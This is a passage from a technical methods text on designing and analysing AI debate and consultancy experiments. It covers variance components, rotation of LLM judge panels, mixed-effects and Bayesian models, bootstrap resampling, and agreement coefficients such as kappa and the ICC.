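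When judges ask their own questions, they can't all judge the same transcript, because each judge's questions produce a different one. One solution is to have another person or a model ask the questions. In Khan and colleagues' static consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant and a person judged the transcript. Experimenters could also show a finished interactive transcript to other judges. If these judges do worse than the judge who asked the questions, that judge probably benefited from asking about their own doubts.

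LLM judges make the separation easy. Khan and colleagues gave several LLM judges identical transcripts on 400 questions, so the higher accuracy of the stronger judges under debate can't be due to better debates. If each LLM judge also reads each transcript several times, experimenters can separate random variation in its verdicts from its particular reaction to that transcript. Repeats help only if the judge picks its words partly at random. Khan and colleagues set their LLM judges to a temperature of zero, which makes a model always choose the most probable word, so repeated verdicts would be nearly identical.

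### Stories, answer positions and sides

Questions about the same story share its difficulties, so 40 questions from eight stories contain less information than 40 questions from 40 stories. Suppose the question variance of 0.03 is 0.01 between stories plus 0.02 between questions about the same story. Question sampling alone then gives accuracy under one protocol a standard error of 2.7 points with 40 stories and 4.2 points with eight. When two protocols are compared on the same questions, differences between stories matter only if the effect of the protocol varies from story to story.

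A human judge who reads a debate about a story may learn parts of the plot that help with later questions about it. Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by using one question per story with human judges, but that makes it impossible to tell story effects from question effects. To separate them, experimenters need several questions for at least some of the stories, and should give each of a story's questions to a different human judge.

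Answer positions need balancing too. Khan and colleagues found that swapping the two answers, with the arguments unchanged, could change LLM judges' accuracy a lot, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo. People showed little such bias when they had a transcript to read. The researchers had LLM judges decide each debate twice, once in each order, and could reuse the transcript because the debaters' instructions left out the labels A and B. In interactive sessions, judges often address a debater by label, so each order needs its own debate. Two verdicts on the same transcript in opposite orders are not independent, so experimenters should average them before counting.

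Debate balances the sides automatically when copies of one model argue against each other. If the debaters differ, each should argue for both answers, as in Khan and colleagues' debater tournament, because one answer may be easier to defend. For consultancy, Khan and colleagues had LLM judges decide each question once with an honest consultant and once with a dishonest one. With human judges, they assigned the consultant's side at random each time instead of giving every judge equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants. A judge who expects equal numbers and has agreed with the first few consultants may start to distrust the rest.

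Random assignment leaves some judges with more honest consultants than others, which distorts their raw scores. Khan and colleagues corrected for this by averaging each judge's accuracy with honest consultants and accuracy with lying ones. For example, a judge who is right about seven of eight honest consultants (87.5%) and two of four lying ones (50%) has a raw accuracy of 75% but a corrected accuracy of 69%.

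### Linking groups of judges and questions

When judging takes a long time, experimenters may want to divide both judges and questions into groups. In an example by Judd and colleagues, 30 participants can give 15 responses each. If they all respond to the same items, the experiment covers only 15 items. Three groups of ten participants, each with its own 15 items, cover 45 with the same effort, and conditions can still be compared fairly within each group.

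Judges from different groups are harder to compare because they judge different questions. If one group scores 80% and another 70%, the first may have better judges or easier questions. Having both groups judge some of the same questions can show which. If both score 75% on the shared questions, the gap on the others was probably due to difficulty. One shared question is enough to link the groups in principle, but the comparison then depends on a handful of verdicts.

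Khan and colleagues' experiments shared judges but not questions. Before the main test, they ran seven smaller experiments with human judges, varying the debater model, its instructions and the length of arguments. Each experiment needed new questions because the judges remembered the old ones. Accuracy in static debates ranged from 86% to 92% across their experiments, and there is no way to tell how much of this variation was due to the questions. They could have linked two experiments by splitting the judges in half. One half would judge set 1 in the first experiment and set 2 in the second, and the other half would do the reverse. Both experiments would then use both sets, and no judge would see a question twice.

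Debaters and judges also need links, which the five pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues lacked. Crossing three debater models with three judge models takes nine pairings and separates their effects, although experimenters may have to drop some pairings because the judge is stronger than the debater. If running all nine pairings on every question is too expensive, experimenters can rotate them across questions in a Latin square. They can still estimate the main effects of debaters and judges, but they can't separate the interactions with questions from the rest of the noise.

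### Rotating a panel of LLM judges

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, asked how best to allocate a limited number of calls to LLM judges when scoring chat answers, not debates. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times, and the same five models scored every answer from 1 to 10. The researchers wanted to estimate the average score that the whole panel would give a model.

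In their analysis, a score depends on the question, the luck of the particular answer, the judge's offset (how much more lenient or strict the judge is than the panel average) and a remainder. With n questions, m answers to each, and K judges drawn at random from a panel of N to score every answer, the variance of a model's average score is

σ²question ÷ n + σ²answer ÷ nm + σ²rest ÷ nmK + (σ²judge ÷ K) × (N − K) ÷ (N − 1).

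The last term doesn't contain n or m, so adding questions or answers can't reduce it. It equals σ²judge with one judge and falls to zero when the whole panel is used. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the weakest of the five models, σ²judge was 0.947. The total variance with one judge and one answer per question was 0.988, so nearly all of it came from the choice of judge. This share was above 94% for every model on MT-Bench.

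Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of allocating the same number of calls. The table compares them at five calls per question. It omits the question term, which is the same for all three. The figures for Qwen are calculated from the published variance components. The last column shows how often the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's choice when the researchers repeatedly drew subsets of the scores.

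| Allocation | Variance | For Qwen | Different top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five judges score one answer | (5σ²answer + σ²rest) ÷ 5n | 0.0070 | 27% |
| A random judge scores each of five answers | (σ²answer + σ²judge + σ²rest) ÷ 5n | 0.0067 | 33% |
| Rotation: each judge scores one of five answers | (σ²answer + σ²rest) ÷ 5n | 0.0044 | 20% |

Having all five judges score one answer cancels their offsets, but a lucky answer then affects all five scores. If judges are assigned at random to five different answers, a lenient judge may come up three times. Rotation avoids both problems by having each judge score a different one of the five answers. It reduced the variance by 27% to 40% compared with random assignment, depending on the model. When a single judge did all the scoring, the top-ranked model differed from the panel's about half the time, even with 50 calls per question.

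Rotation also works with one call per question, if the judges take turns. The experimenters have to shuffle the questions first, or one judge might get most of the questions on a topic. Rotation doesn't always help, though. On MindEval, a test of simulated mental health support, all three allocations found the panel's top model every time.

These results depend on treating the five judges as fixed. The offsets cancel only relative to this panel's average, which would differ for another panel. If all five judges overrate long answers, the average will too. Rotation also cancels only a judge's average offset. A judge who is strict about maths but not about writing still adds noise, which Zhu and colleagues include in the remainder. More calls reduce this noise but never cancel it. Experimenters also can't measure a judge's offset on one benchmark and subtract it on another, because offsets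 vary between benchmarks. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

### Rotation with debate transcripts

In a debate experiment, judges read transcripts instead of answers and give verdicts instead of scores. With five LLM judges, the experimenters would hold five debates and five consultancies on each question and give every judge one of each. The judges' general skill then cancels out when the two protocols are compared. Shared bias is less of a problem than with chat scores because each question has a known correct answer. A mistake that all five judges make lowers the measured accuracy instead of going unnoticed in the panel average.

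The rotation must not be synchronized with anything else that alternates between questions. If four judges take turns and the correct answer comes first on every other question, each judge will always see it in the same position. Either randomizing the answer order separately for each judge or using every combination of judge, answer order and consultant's side before repeating any prevents this.

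Rotation may still be the wrong choice for debates, because Zhu and colleagues count only judge calls and leave out the compute needed to generate new answers. Generating a debate can take much more compute than judging it. One of Khan and colleagues' debates, with three rounds, two debaters and 16 versions of each argument, took at least 96 generated arguments, while an LLM judge needed only a call or two to decide it. If a new transcript takes c times as much compute as a verdict, the best number of judges per transcript is roughly the square root of c × σ²e ÷ σ²T, where σ²e covers everything that is new to each verdict. With c = 20 and σ²e twice as large as σ²T, this comes to about six, so all five judges should read every transcript. When transcripts take almost no compute, one judge per transcript is best, as in Zhu and colleagues' analysis.

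With rotation, σ²T and σ²e also can't be estimated separately, because each transcript gets only one verdict. Zhu and colleagues could estimate their components only because every judge had scored every answer. Experimenters who don't know how much transcripts affect verdicts can first run a small crossed pilot, in which all the judges read the same few transcripts, and then decide whether to rotate. With human judges, though, a verdict usually costs more than a transcript. Khan and colleagues paid their judges $35 an hour, so a new transcript for each verdict probably cost little compared with the judge's time.

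## Estimating the variance components from verdicts

The examples so far have used made-up variance components. Real ones have to be estimated from verdicts, and the calculation is simplest for a balanced table, in which every judge decides every question equally often. The first section's table of three judges and four questions is balanced. The squared differences between its twelve verdicts and their overall average add up to 2.92, which splits into 1.58 for questions, 0.17 for judges and 1.17 for the remainder.

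The next step is to divide each sum by its degrees of freedom (the number of values free to vary), which gives a mean square. Four question averages have three degrees of freedom, because the overall average and any three of them determine the fourth.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.58 | 3 | 0.528 | σ²rest + 3σ²Q |
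| Judges | 0.17 | 2 | 0.083 | σ²rest + 4σ²J |
| Remainder | 1.17 | 6 | 0.194 | σ²rest |

The last column shows each mean square's average over many repetitions of the experiment with new judges and questions. Even equally good judges would have different averages by chance, which contributes σ²rest. Real differences between judges add σ²J, multiplied by four because each judge decided four questions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, derives these expected values and solves for the components by subtraction. For questions, this gives (0.528 − 0.194) ÷ 3 = 0.111. For judges, it gives (0.083 − 0.194) ÷ 4 = −0.028, which is impossible for a variance. Negative estimates are common in small tables, and there are several ways to deal with them.

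In this table, σ²rest combines the judge-by-question interaction and chance, and only repeated verdicts can separate the two. Suppose ten judges each decide the same 40 questions twice, each time on a new transcript from the same debaters. The invented mean squares below give the variance components used in the earlier example of 1,000 verdicts.

| Source | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | Expected value | Estimated component |
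|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 39 | 0.7675 | σ²e + 2σ²JQ + 20σ²Q | (0.7675 − 0.1675) ÷ 20 = 0.030 |
| Judges | 9 | 0.9675 | σ²e + 2σ²JQ + 80σ²J | (0.9675 − 0.1675) ÷ 80 = 0.010 |
| Judge-by-question interaction | 351 | 0.1675 | σ²e + 2σ²JQ | (0.1675 − 0.1275) ÷ 2 = 0.020 |
| Repeats | 400 | 0.1275 | σ²e | 0.1275 |

Here σ²e includes variation from both the transcript and chance in the judge's decision. Anand ran every combination of system, question and judge three times for the same reason.

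This method works for right-or-wrong verdicts because it doesn't assume that the effects are normally distributed. Confidence intervals for the components usually do assume this. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) develops theory for small samples of categorical verdicts, but only for balanced tables.

### Unbalanced data and the model formula

Most experiments leave gaps in the table of verdicts. Khan and colleagues' judges gave 953 of 987 possible verdicts, but in other experiments the verdicts are spread much less evenly. When judges decide different questions, a judge's average depends partly on how hard those questions were, so simple subtraction no longer separates the judge's effect from the questions' difficulty.

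The usual solution is restricted maximum likelihood (REML). Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the variances that make the observed data most probable. It tends to underestimate the true variances because it treats the estimated averages as exactly known. REML corrects for this, much as dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects an ordinary sample variance. In a balanced table, REML and the mean squares give the same answer as long as no estimate is negative. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) relies on this equivalence in a study where seven LLMs scored the same material.

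In the notation of lme4, a widely used package for the statistics language R, a model for comparing protocols looks like this:

```
correct ~ protocol + (1 | judge) + (1 | question) + (1 | judge:question)
          + (1 | protocol:judge) + (1 | protocol:question)
```

The outcome is on the left, and `protocol` is a fixed effect. `(1 | judge)` gives each judge a separate shift up or down and estimates the variance of those shifts, σ²J. The colon marks an interaction, so `(1 | protocol:judge)` corresponds to σ²PJ, the variation in how much a protocol helps different judges. The model includes the residual σ²e automatically.

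Experimenters with several debater pairs can add `(1 | debaters)` and `(1 | protocol:debaters)`. They can also add `(1 | transcript)` if several judges read each transcript. They have to leave out any term that their design can't separate from the noise, such as `(1 | judge:question)` in the rotated design, where each judge decides each question only once.

The function `lmer` fits this formula as a linear model. With `family = binomial`, `glmer` fits it as a logistic model, which is designed for outcomes that are either right or wrong. `glmer` approximates ordinary maximum likelihood, so it tends to underestimate the variance between judges when there are few of them.

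### The probability scale and the logit scale

A linear model adds effects in percentage points, which can lead to impossible predictions. If judges get a question right 95% of the time on average, the model predicts that a judge who is ten points better than average will get it right 105% of the time.

A logistic model avoids this by adding the effects on the logit scale. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). It is 0 at 50%, 1.10 at 75% and 2.75 at 94%, and has no upper or lower limit. An advantage of one logit raises accuracy from 50% to 73%, but only from 94% to 98%.

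The two scales also treat chance differently. On the probability scale, the chance variance of a verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy, so it falls from 0.25 at 50% accuracy to 0.19 at 75% and 0.06 at 94%. On the logit scale, one can picture a hidden score behind each verdict, which is the sum of the judge's effect, the question's effect and so on, plus a random draw. The verdict is right if the score is above zero. The draw follows a logistic distribution, whose variance is π²/3, or about 3.29, whatever the accuracy. This variance is set by convention rather than estimated from the data, and it fixes the unit for everything else in the model.

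A component's share of the variance can therefore change a lot between scales. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three LLM judges classify 141 AI responses as safe or unsafe. Each judge classified every response eight times under each combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

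| Source of variance | Linear model | Logistic model |
|---|---|---|
| Response-by-judge interaction | 44% | 87% |
| Chance | 29% | 2% |
| Differences between responses in the same hazard category | 18% | 7% |
| Everything else | 9% | 4% |

Both columns describe the same verdicts. If chance is 1.8% of the total on the logit scale and its variance is 3.29, the interaction has a variance of about 159, or a standard deviation of 12.6 logits. Moving 12.6 logits up from 50% gives a probability of 99.9997%. Under the logistic model, then, judges disagreed with each other about some responses but hardly ever changed their own verdicts. Because 100% is infinitely far from 50% on the logit scale, near-perfect consistency produces a very large interaction, and its exact size means little. When Messing's judges chose between two responses, which gave less lopsided results, the interaction was about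 38% on both scales.

LLM judges that read the same debate transcript repeatedly will probably be just as consistent, so a logistic model could greatly overestimate how much they disagree. Messing uses the linear model for the main results because its components are easier to interpret and to use in planning. Messing considers it adequate when the outcome occurs between 30% and 70% of the time, and recommends checking it against a logistic model at more extreme rates. Accuracy in debate experiments is often between 75% and 90%, so it makes sense to fit both models. The linear components can be used directly in the standard error formulas of the previous sections, but the logit components need to be converted first.

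### Judges as a random factor in an early debate experiment

Between February and August 2023, Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions from 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges were correct in 84% of 154 human debate sessions and 74% of 96 human consultancy sessions, a difference that gave p = 0.04 in a test that treated all sessions as independent. Michael and colleagues also fitted a logistic mixed-effects model to check this result.

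The mix of judges varied between the four settings, so debate might have come out ahead because better judges happened to judge more of the debates. To control for this, the researchers modelled the logit of the probability that judge j is right in setting s as

β₀ + βₛ + uⱼ + uₛⱼ.

Here β₀ is the value for an average judge in human debates, and βₛ is the fixed difference between setting s and human debates. The random effect uⱼ is judge j's general skill, and uₛⱼ is that judge's additional strength or weakness in setting s. The model has a separate variance of uₛⱼ for each setting, so judges can differ more in one setting than in another.

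The estimate of β₀ was 1.8, which corresponds to an accuracy of 86%. Human consultancy was 0.7 logits lower, at 75%. The difference remained statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

The published variances also show how much judges mattered in each setting. The variance of uⱼ was 0.2, and the variance of uₛⱼ was 0 for human debate, 0.3 for human consultancy, 0.6 for AI debate and 2.8 for AI consultancy. In human consultancy, for example, the judge variance is 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and its share on the logit scale is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 3.29), or 13%. The last two columns of the table give these estimates converted to probabilities.

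| Setting | Sessions | Judge variance (logit scale) | Judge share, logit scale | Judge share, probability scale | Accuracy of judges one standard deviation below and above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 0.2 | 6% | 3% | 79% and 90% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 0.5 | 13% | 9% | 60% and 86% |
| AI debate | 87 | 0.8 | 20% | 12% | 60% and 90% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 3.0 | 48% | 31% | 52% and 97% |

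If these estimates are right, the choice of judge made little difference in human debates but a large difference in AI consultancies, where a fairly weak judge would do hardly better than guessing. The estimated spread among judges is smaller for human debate than for human consultancy, which agrees with what Khan and colleagues found. But the estimate for AI consultancy comes from 76 verdicts divided among at most 19 judges, and Michael and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the variances. A few judges with unusually good or bad runs could have produced much of the spread in AI consultancy.

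AI consultancy also shows how the coefficients of a logistic model can be misread. Judges were right 80% of the time in AI consultancy and 84% in human debates, yet βₛ for AI consultancy was 0.0. This coefficient describes a judge of average skill, who would be right 86% of the time in both settings. When judges vary a lot, the weak ones lose more accuracy than the strong ones gain, because nobody can exceed 100%. Averaged over all judges, the model's prediction for AI consultancy is only about 77%. Experimenters who want to report judge accuracy should therefore average the predicted probabilities over the whole population of judges, not just give the probability for an average judge.

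### What the model leaves out

Michael and colleagues' model has no term for the question, the story, the debater or the side a consultant argued for. They checked for question and story effects separately, by comparing the variance of verdicts within questions and within stories with the overall variance. If some questions were much harder than others, verdicts on the same question would tend to agree, and the variance within questions would be smaller than the overall variance. For human debates, it was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall, so they found no clear sign that the question mattered.

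This check was too weak to find a moderate effect. A question with only one debate provides no information about variation within questions, and with 155 human debates on roughly 107 questions, at most 48 questions can have had a second debate. A within-question variance of 0.15 estimated from 48 pairs of verdicts has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.09 to 0.21. If questions accounted for 20% of the overall variance, the true within-question variance would be 0.10, which is inside that interval.

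A question effect of that size would be enough to change the conclusion. If the two protocols used different questions, it would raise the variance of the difference between debate and consultancy by about 10%, enough to move a p-value of 0.04 above 0.05. A p-value of 0.0487 would cross 0.05 with a rise of just over 1%. Any questions that appeared under both protocols would make the increase in variance smaller. Leaving out debater terms could also change the conclusion, since the same few people argued in many sessions.

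A random effect can't correct for a difference in timing either. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in June, four months after they began collecting debates. When they started holding regular feedback sessions, the participants were already experienced with human debates but still learning how to handle consultancies, so some of debate's lead may be due to practice. The result is still evidence in favour of debate, but the p-value is a poor measure of how strong that evidence is.

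### Zero and negative estimates

The estimated judge component in the twelve-verdict table was −0.028 because the judges' averages were closer together than chance alone would normally make them. The judges may still have differed in accuracy. Suppose the true judge component were 0.01, so that judges' accuracies had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and the other components were as in the example of 1,000 verdicts. With three judges and four questions, the estimate would still be negative about half the time.

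The simplest remedy is to report a negative estimate as zero. In a design with many interactions, setting it to zero before calculating the remaining components would distort their estimates. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) estimates 31 effects, starting with the highest-order interaction. It keeps negative values throughout the calculation and sets them to zero only in the report.

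REML doesn't allow negative variances. For the twelve verdicts, it sets the judge component to zero and re-estimates the others, which changes the question component from 0.111 to 0.120 and the remainder from 0.194 to 0.167. In lme4, a "singular fit" warning often means that a component was estimated at zero. Messing notes that this happens routinely when the true variance is small, and advises researchers to report it.

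Estimating σ²PJ as zero can make the standard error too small. The formula for comparing protocols then ignores differences in how much judges benefit from debate, so the interval for judges in general shrinks to the interval for the judges who took part. To check whether this matters, experimenters can repeat the calculation with the largest value of σ²PJ that fits their data reasonably well. If the conclusion changes, they have too few judges to support it.

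Researchers can also test whether a component is zero by fitting the model with and without it. The usual likelihood-ratio test gives p-values that are too large here, because a variance cannot be negative. With the correct reference distribution, which Stanford AIMS Lab describes, the p-value for a single component is half as large, so p = 0.08 from standard software becomes 0.04. However, Stanford AIMS Lab considers this test easy to misuse and prefers cross-validation, which checks whether the extra term improves predictions for data left out of the fit. With either method, failing to detect a judge effect with only five judges does not justify dropping the judge term.

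### Factors with three to five members

The precision of a variance component depends mainly on how many members of the factor, such as judges, the experiment includes. In the earlier design, judges decide 40 questions twice. If the estimated standard deviation between judges is ten percentage points and the judges' effects are roughly normal, the 95% confidence intervals are as follows.

| Number of judges | Verdicts | Interval for the standard deviation between judges |
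|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 | 3 to 69 points |
| 5 | 400 | 5 to 31 points |
| 10 | 800 | 6 to 20 points |
| 20 | 1,600 | 7 to 15 points |
| 50 | 4,000 | 8 to 13 points |

With three judges, the interval includes impossible values, since the standard deviation of an accuracy can't exceed 50 points. Adding questions would barely help. Even with ten judges, the variance is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

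Errors in the components carry over to any confidence interval calculated from them. In Messing's simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% to 90% of the time when a factor had about three members. A parametric bootstrap raised this to 95%. It uses the fitted model to simulate many new datasets, analyses each in the same way and measures how much the results vary. But it can't correct for a component that was wrongly estimated as zero. If the judge component is estimated as zero, for example, the simulated judges will all be identical.

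Experimenters who treat a handful of LLM judges as fixed may want to know how much those judges differ. The raw spread of the judges' scores is too large because it includes chance variation. Zhu and colleagues corrected it by averaging the squares of the judges' offsets and subtracting the part due to chance. Suppose judges with an average accuracy of 80% decide 40 questions each, and their scores have a standard deviation of 8 points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. The real differences therefore have a variance of about 64 − 40 = 24, or a standard deviation of about 4.9 points.

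### Bayesian models

A Bayesian analysis combines the verdicts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible different values of a variance component are before the experiment. It gives a range of plausible values rather than one best estimate, so a small experiment doesn't lead to the conclusion that the judge variance is exactly zero. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework and software package for analysing AI evaluations in this way.

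Their models, like other mixed-effects models, use partial pooling, which pulls each member's estimate towards the average of its group. The pull is stronger for members with less data. Suppose judges average 80% accuracy with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, and one judge gets nine out of ten questions right. The best estimate of that judge's long-run accuracy is about 84%, because a score of 90% on ten questions is probably partly luck.

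Luettgau and colleagues give most of their standard deviations a half-normal prior, the upper half of a normal distribution centred on zero. The prior's scale sets how much variation is considered plausible before seeing the data. In one example, they used a scale of 0.1 for differences between the coding and reasoning tasks, which puts 95% of the prior probability below 0.2 logits. The data outweighed this prior because there were more than 1,000 answers for each kind of task, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated accuracy was 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning.

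A debate experiment with a few dozen verdicts per judge couldn't override a narrow prior so easily. On the logit scale, the standard deviations between judges implied by Michael and colleagues' model range from 0.45 to 1.7. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 would give almost no probability to any of these values and make judges look much more alike than they are. A scale of 1 seems more sensible for judges, as it puts 95% of the probability below about 2 logits. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before the analysis to check whether they imply a believable range of results. With few judges, experimenters should also repeat the analysis with a wider and a narrower prior, because the answer may depend on the prior almost as much as on the verdicts.

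Luettgau and colleagues also deal with the all-or-nothing pattern that inflated Messing's logistic shares. They gave AI models about ten attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of AI agents, and found that a model usually succeeded every time or failed every time on a given task. An ordinary binomial model fits such data badly because it assumes that most success rates cluster around a typical value. They instead used a beta-binomial model, which draws each task's success rate from a flexible distribution that can concentrate near 0 and 1. The same approach would suit an LLM judge that reads each transcript ten times.

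The institute has published similar models for LLM judges, which it calls autograders. In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) turn each question about a judge into a term in a regression. To test whether judges favour answers from their own model, they include an interaction between the judge and the model that wrote the answer. To test whether judges prefer longer answers, they include length. When comparing people with LLMs in general, they nest individual judges within the two types, so that one person's unusual strictness isn't attributed to people in general. For scores from 1 to 10, they use an ordered logistic model, which estimates where each judge's hidden impression crosses from one score to the next.

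Most of these terms transfer to debate, with the debater model replacing the model that wrote the answer. The same regression can estimate the effect of the protocol and the judges' biases. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate their models only on simulated data, so their examples show how to find such biases but not how large they are in practice. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that they chose Bayesian methods mainly to account for uncertainty when data are noisy or scarce.

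A 2026 follow-up to HiBayES, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods. Those that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates and could produce spurious differences between AI models. On a test of AI agents, the Bayesian estimates of how much extra reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. This is encouraging for small debate experiments, but a strong prior also makes estimates stable, even when they are wrong. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) adds that existing knowledge can be hard to express as a prior, and that Bayesian models can take more computation than resampling.

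### Resampling judges and questions together

Experimenters who don't want to rely on a model can use a bootstrap. They draw a new sample at random from their data, with replacement, so that some items appear several times and others not at all. They calculate the result from it, repeat this thousands of times and take the range of the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

In a bootstrap, the choice of what to resample matters more than the number of resamples. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), on testing AI agents that operate computers, warns that resampling only the repeated runs greatly understates the uncertainty, because this ignores differences between tasks. It recommends resampling at every level, first tasks and then the runs within each task. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*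 (2026) describes two options for nested data, such as several texts by each person. A cluster bootstrap resamples people and keeps all their texts. A hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts within each person, which gives wider intervals.

Because judges and questions are usually crossed, experimenters resample them separately rather than one within the other. They draw a set of judges and a set of questions, each with replacement, and use the drawn judges' verdicts on the drawn questions. If a judge is drawn twice and a question three times, that judge's verdict on that question counts six times. When comparing protocols, experimenters should keep each judge's verdicts under both protocols together, so that differences in skill between judges still cancel.

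In the example of 1,000 verdicts from ten judges and 20 questions, the correct standard error was 5.2 percentage points. Resampling individual verdicts would give about 1.4 points, and resampling both judges and questions would give about 5.5. The second figure is slightly too high because resampling both counts the noise in each judge-question combination about three times. The overestimate is larger when two protocols are compared, because the main effects of judges and questions largely cancel, leaving mostly noise. In the rotated design with 800 verdicts, resampling both would give a standard error of more than 5 points instead of 3.4. A protocol difference that is still clear under this method is therefore fairly safe to accept, but the method may also hide real differences.

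Resampling can't make up for a shortage of judges. Resampling three judges with replacement gives only ten different combinations, and the bootstrap underestimates the variance between judges by a third on average. The bootstrap also fails when every verdict is correct. For the two judges with perfect records in Michael and colleagues' human debates, every new sample would give 100%, so the interval would have no width. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* proposes adding an invented person to the data, who appears in some of the samples and so gives the interval some width. A prior has the same effect in a Bayesian model.

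## Measuring how reliable a judge's verdicts are

A judge can be reliable in at least four senses. It may give the same verdict when it reads the same transcript again. It may keep its verdict when the experimenters swap the two answers or reword its instructions. It may agree with other judges. Finally, its verdicts may be correct, which the first three properties do not guarantee.

Repeatability is the easiest of these to test with an LLM judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts, ten times each, with identical inputs and a temperature of zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 of the prompts. The other ten were close calls, on which two runs disagreed 32% of the time on average, or 6.4% across all 50 prompts. The same model won overall in every run. When verdicts are scored as right or wrong, the variance due to chance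 in the judge's decision is half the disagreement rate. A rate of 6.4% would therefore mean a variance of about 0.03, out of a total of 0.16 for verdicts that are right 80% of the time.

Some flips probably occur because the judge has to pick a winner. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that LLM judges often chose one of two answers even when their own average scores for the two hardly differed. Asking for a probability as well as a verdict would show which debates the judge found close.

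Repeating the judgment can't reveal a bias that is the same every time. A judge that always chose the first answer would never contradict itself on a rerun, but would change its verdict whenever the experimenters swapped the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that LLM judges can have test-retest reliability above 0.95 and still have severe position bias. Checking the judge's confidence won't always reveal the bias either. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when a swap changed its verdict, but sometimes reversed itself while more than 98% sure.

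Swapping the answers tests only for position bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), position bias was at most 0.04 in five models, while bias towards a particular style of answer ranged from 0.10 to 0.76. Experimenters therefore need a separate test for each irrelevant feature that might affect the verdict, such as the style or length of the arguments or the wording of the judge's instructions.

A small made-up example shows why agreement between judges differs from accuracy. Three judges each decide the same eight debates by choosing answer A or B.

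| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | |
| Judge 1 | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | 75% |
| Judge 2 | A | A | A | B | B | B | B | A | 75% |
| Judge 3 | B | A | A | A | A | B | B | B | 75% |

Judges 1 and 2 agree on every debate and are both wrong on debates 4 and 8. Judge 3 is just as accurate but agrees with them only half the time. Someone without the correct answers might drop judge 3 as unreliable, even though only judge 3's verdicts could reveal the other judges' mistakes.

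### Percentage agreement, kappa and the intraclass correlation

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand but can be high by chance. About 94% of the verdicts in Messing's safety data were "safe". Two judges who each said "safe" 94% of the time at random would agree on 89% of the responses.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If the observed agreement is p and the agreement expected by chance is c, kappa is (p − c) ÷ (1 − c). It is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when agreement is no higher than chance, so it would be about 0 for the two random judges.

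In debate experiments, kappa also depends on how the experimenters code the verdicts. Suppose two judges decide the same 100 debates. Both are right on 70, both are wrong on 10, and each is the only one right on 10 of the other 20, so they agree on 80% of the debates. If the experimenters code each verdict by the answer chosen, and each judge chooses A half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.60. If they code each verdict as right or wrong, each judge is right 80% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% and kappa is 0.375.

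Both figures are correct. The 0.60 includes agreement that arises because both judges often find the right answer. The 0.375 measures how much their successes and failures fall on the same debates, which matters more when experimenters want to pool verdicts or replace one judge with another.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) extends the idea to numerical scores and to more than two judges. It is the share of score variance that comes from real differences between the things scored. For the 100 debates, coded as right or wrong, the total variance is 0.16, and differences between debates account for 0.06 of it. The ICC is 0.06 ÷ 0.16 = 0.375, the same as kappa.

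### One coefficient for ranking and another for absolute decisions

Suppose several judges read the same consultancies and report how likely each consultant's answer is to be correct. Some judges are more trusting and report higher probabilities for every answer. If the experimenters only want to find the ten most doubtful consultancies, this doesn't change which ones they pick, because it raises all the probabilities equally. But if they accept every answer with a probability above 80%, a trusting panel will accept more answers than a suspicious one.

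Generalizability theory has a separate coefficient for each purpose. Let σ²C be the variance between consultancies, σ²J the variance between judges in how trusting they are, σ²rest the remaining variance, and n the number of judges whose probabilities the experimenters average.

Ranking: σ²C ÷ (σ²C + σ²rest ÷ n)

Absolute decisions: σ²C ÷ (σ²C + (σ²J + σ²rest) ÷ n)

The ranking coefficient is called the generalizability coefficient, and the absolute coefficient is called the dependability index, or Φ. With invented variances of 0.06 for consultancies, 0.03 for judges and 0.03 for the remainder, one judge gives a ranking coefficient of 0.67 and an absolute coefficient of 0.50. Four judges raise these to 0.89 and 0.80. The ranking formula applies only if every judge reads every consultancy. If each consultancy has its own judges, one may rank higher because its judges were more trusting, so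 the judge variance, σ²J, counts as error for ranking too.

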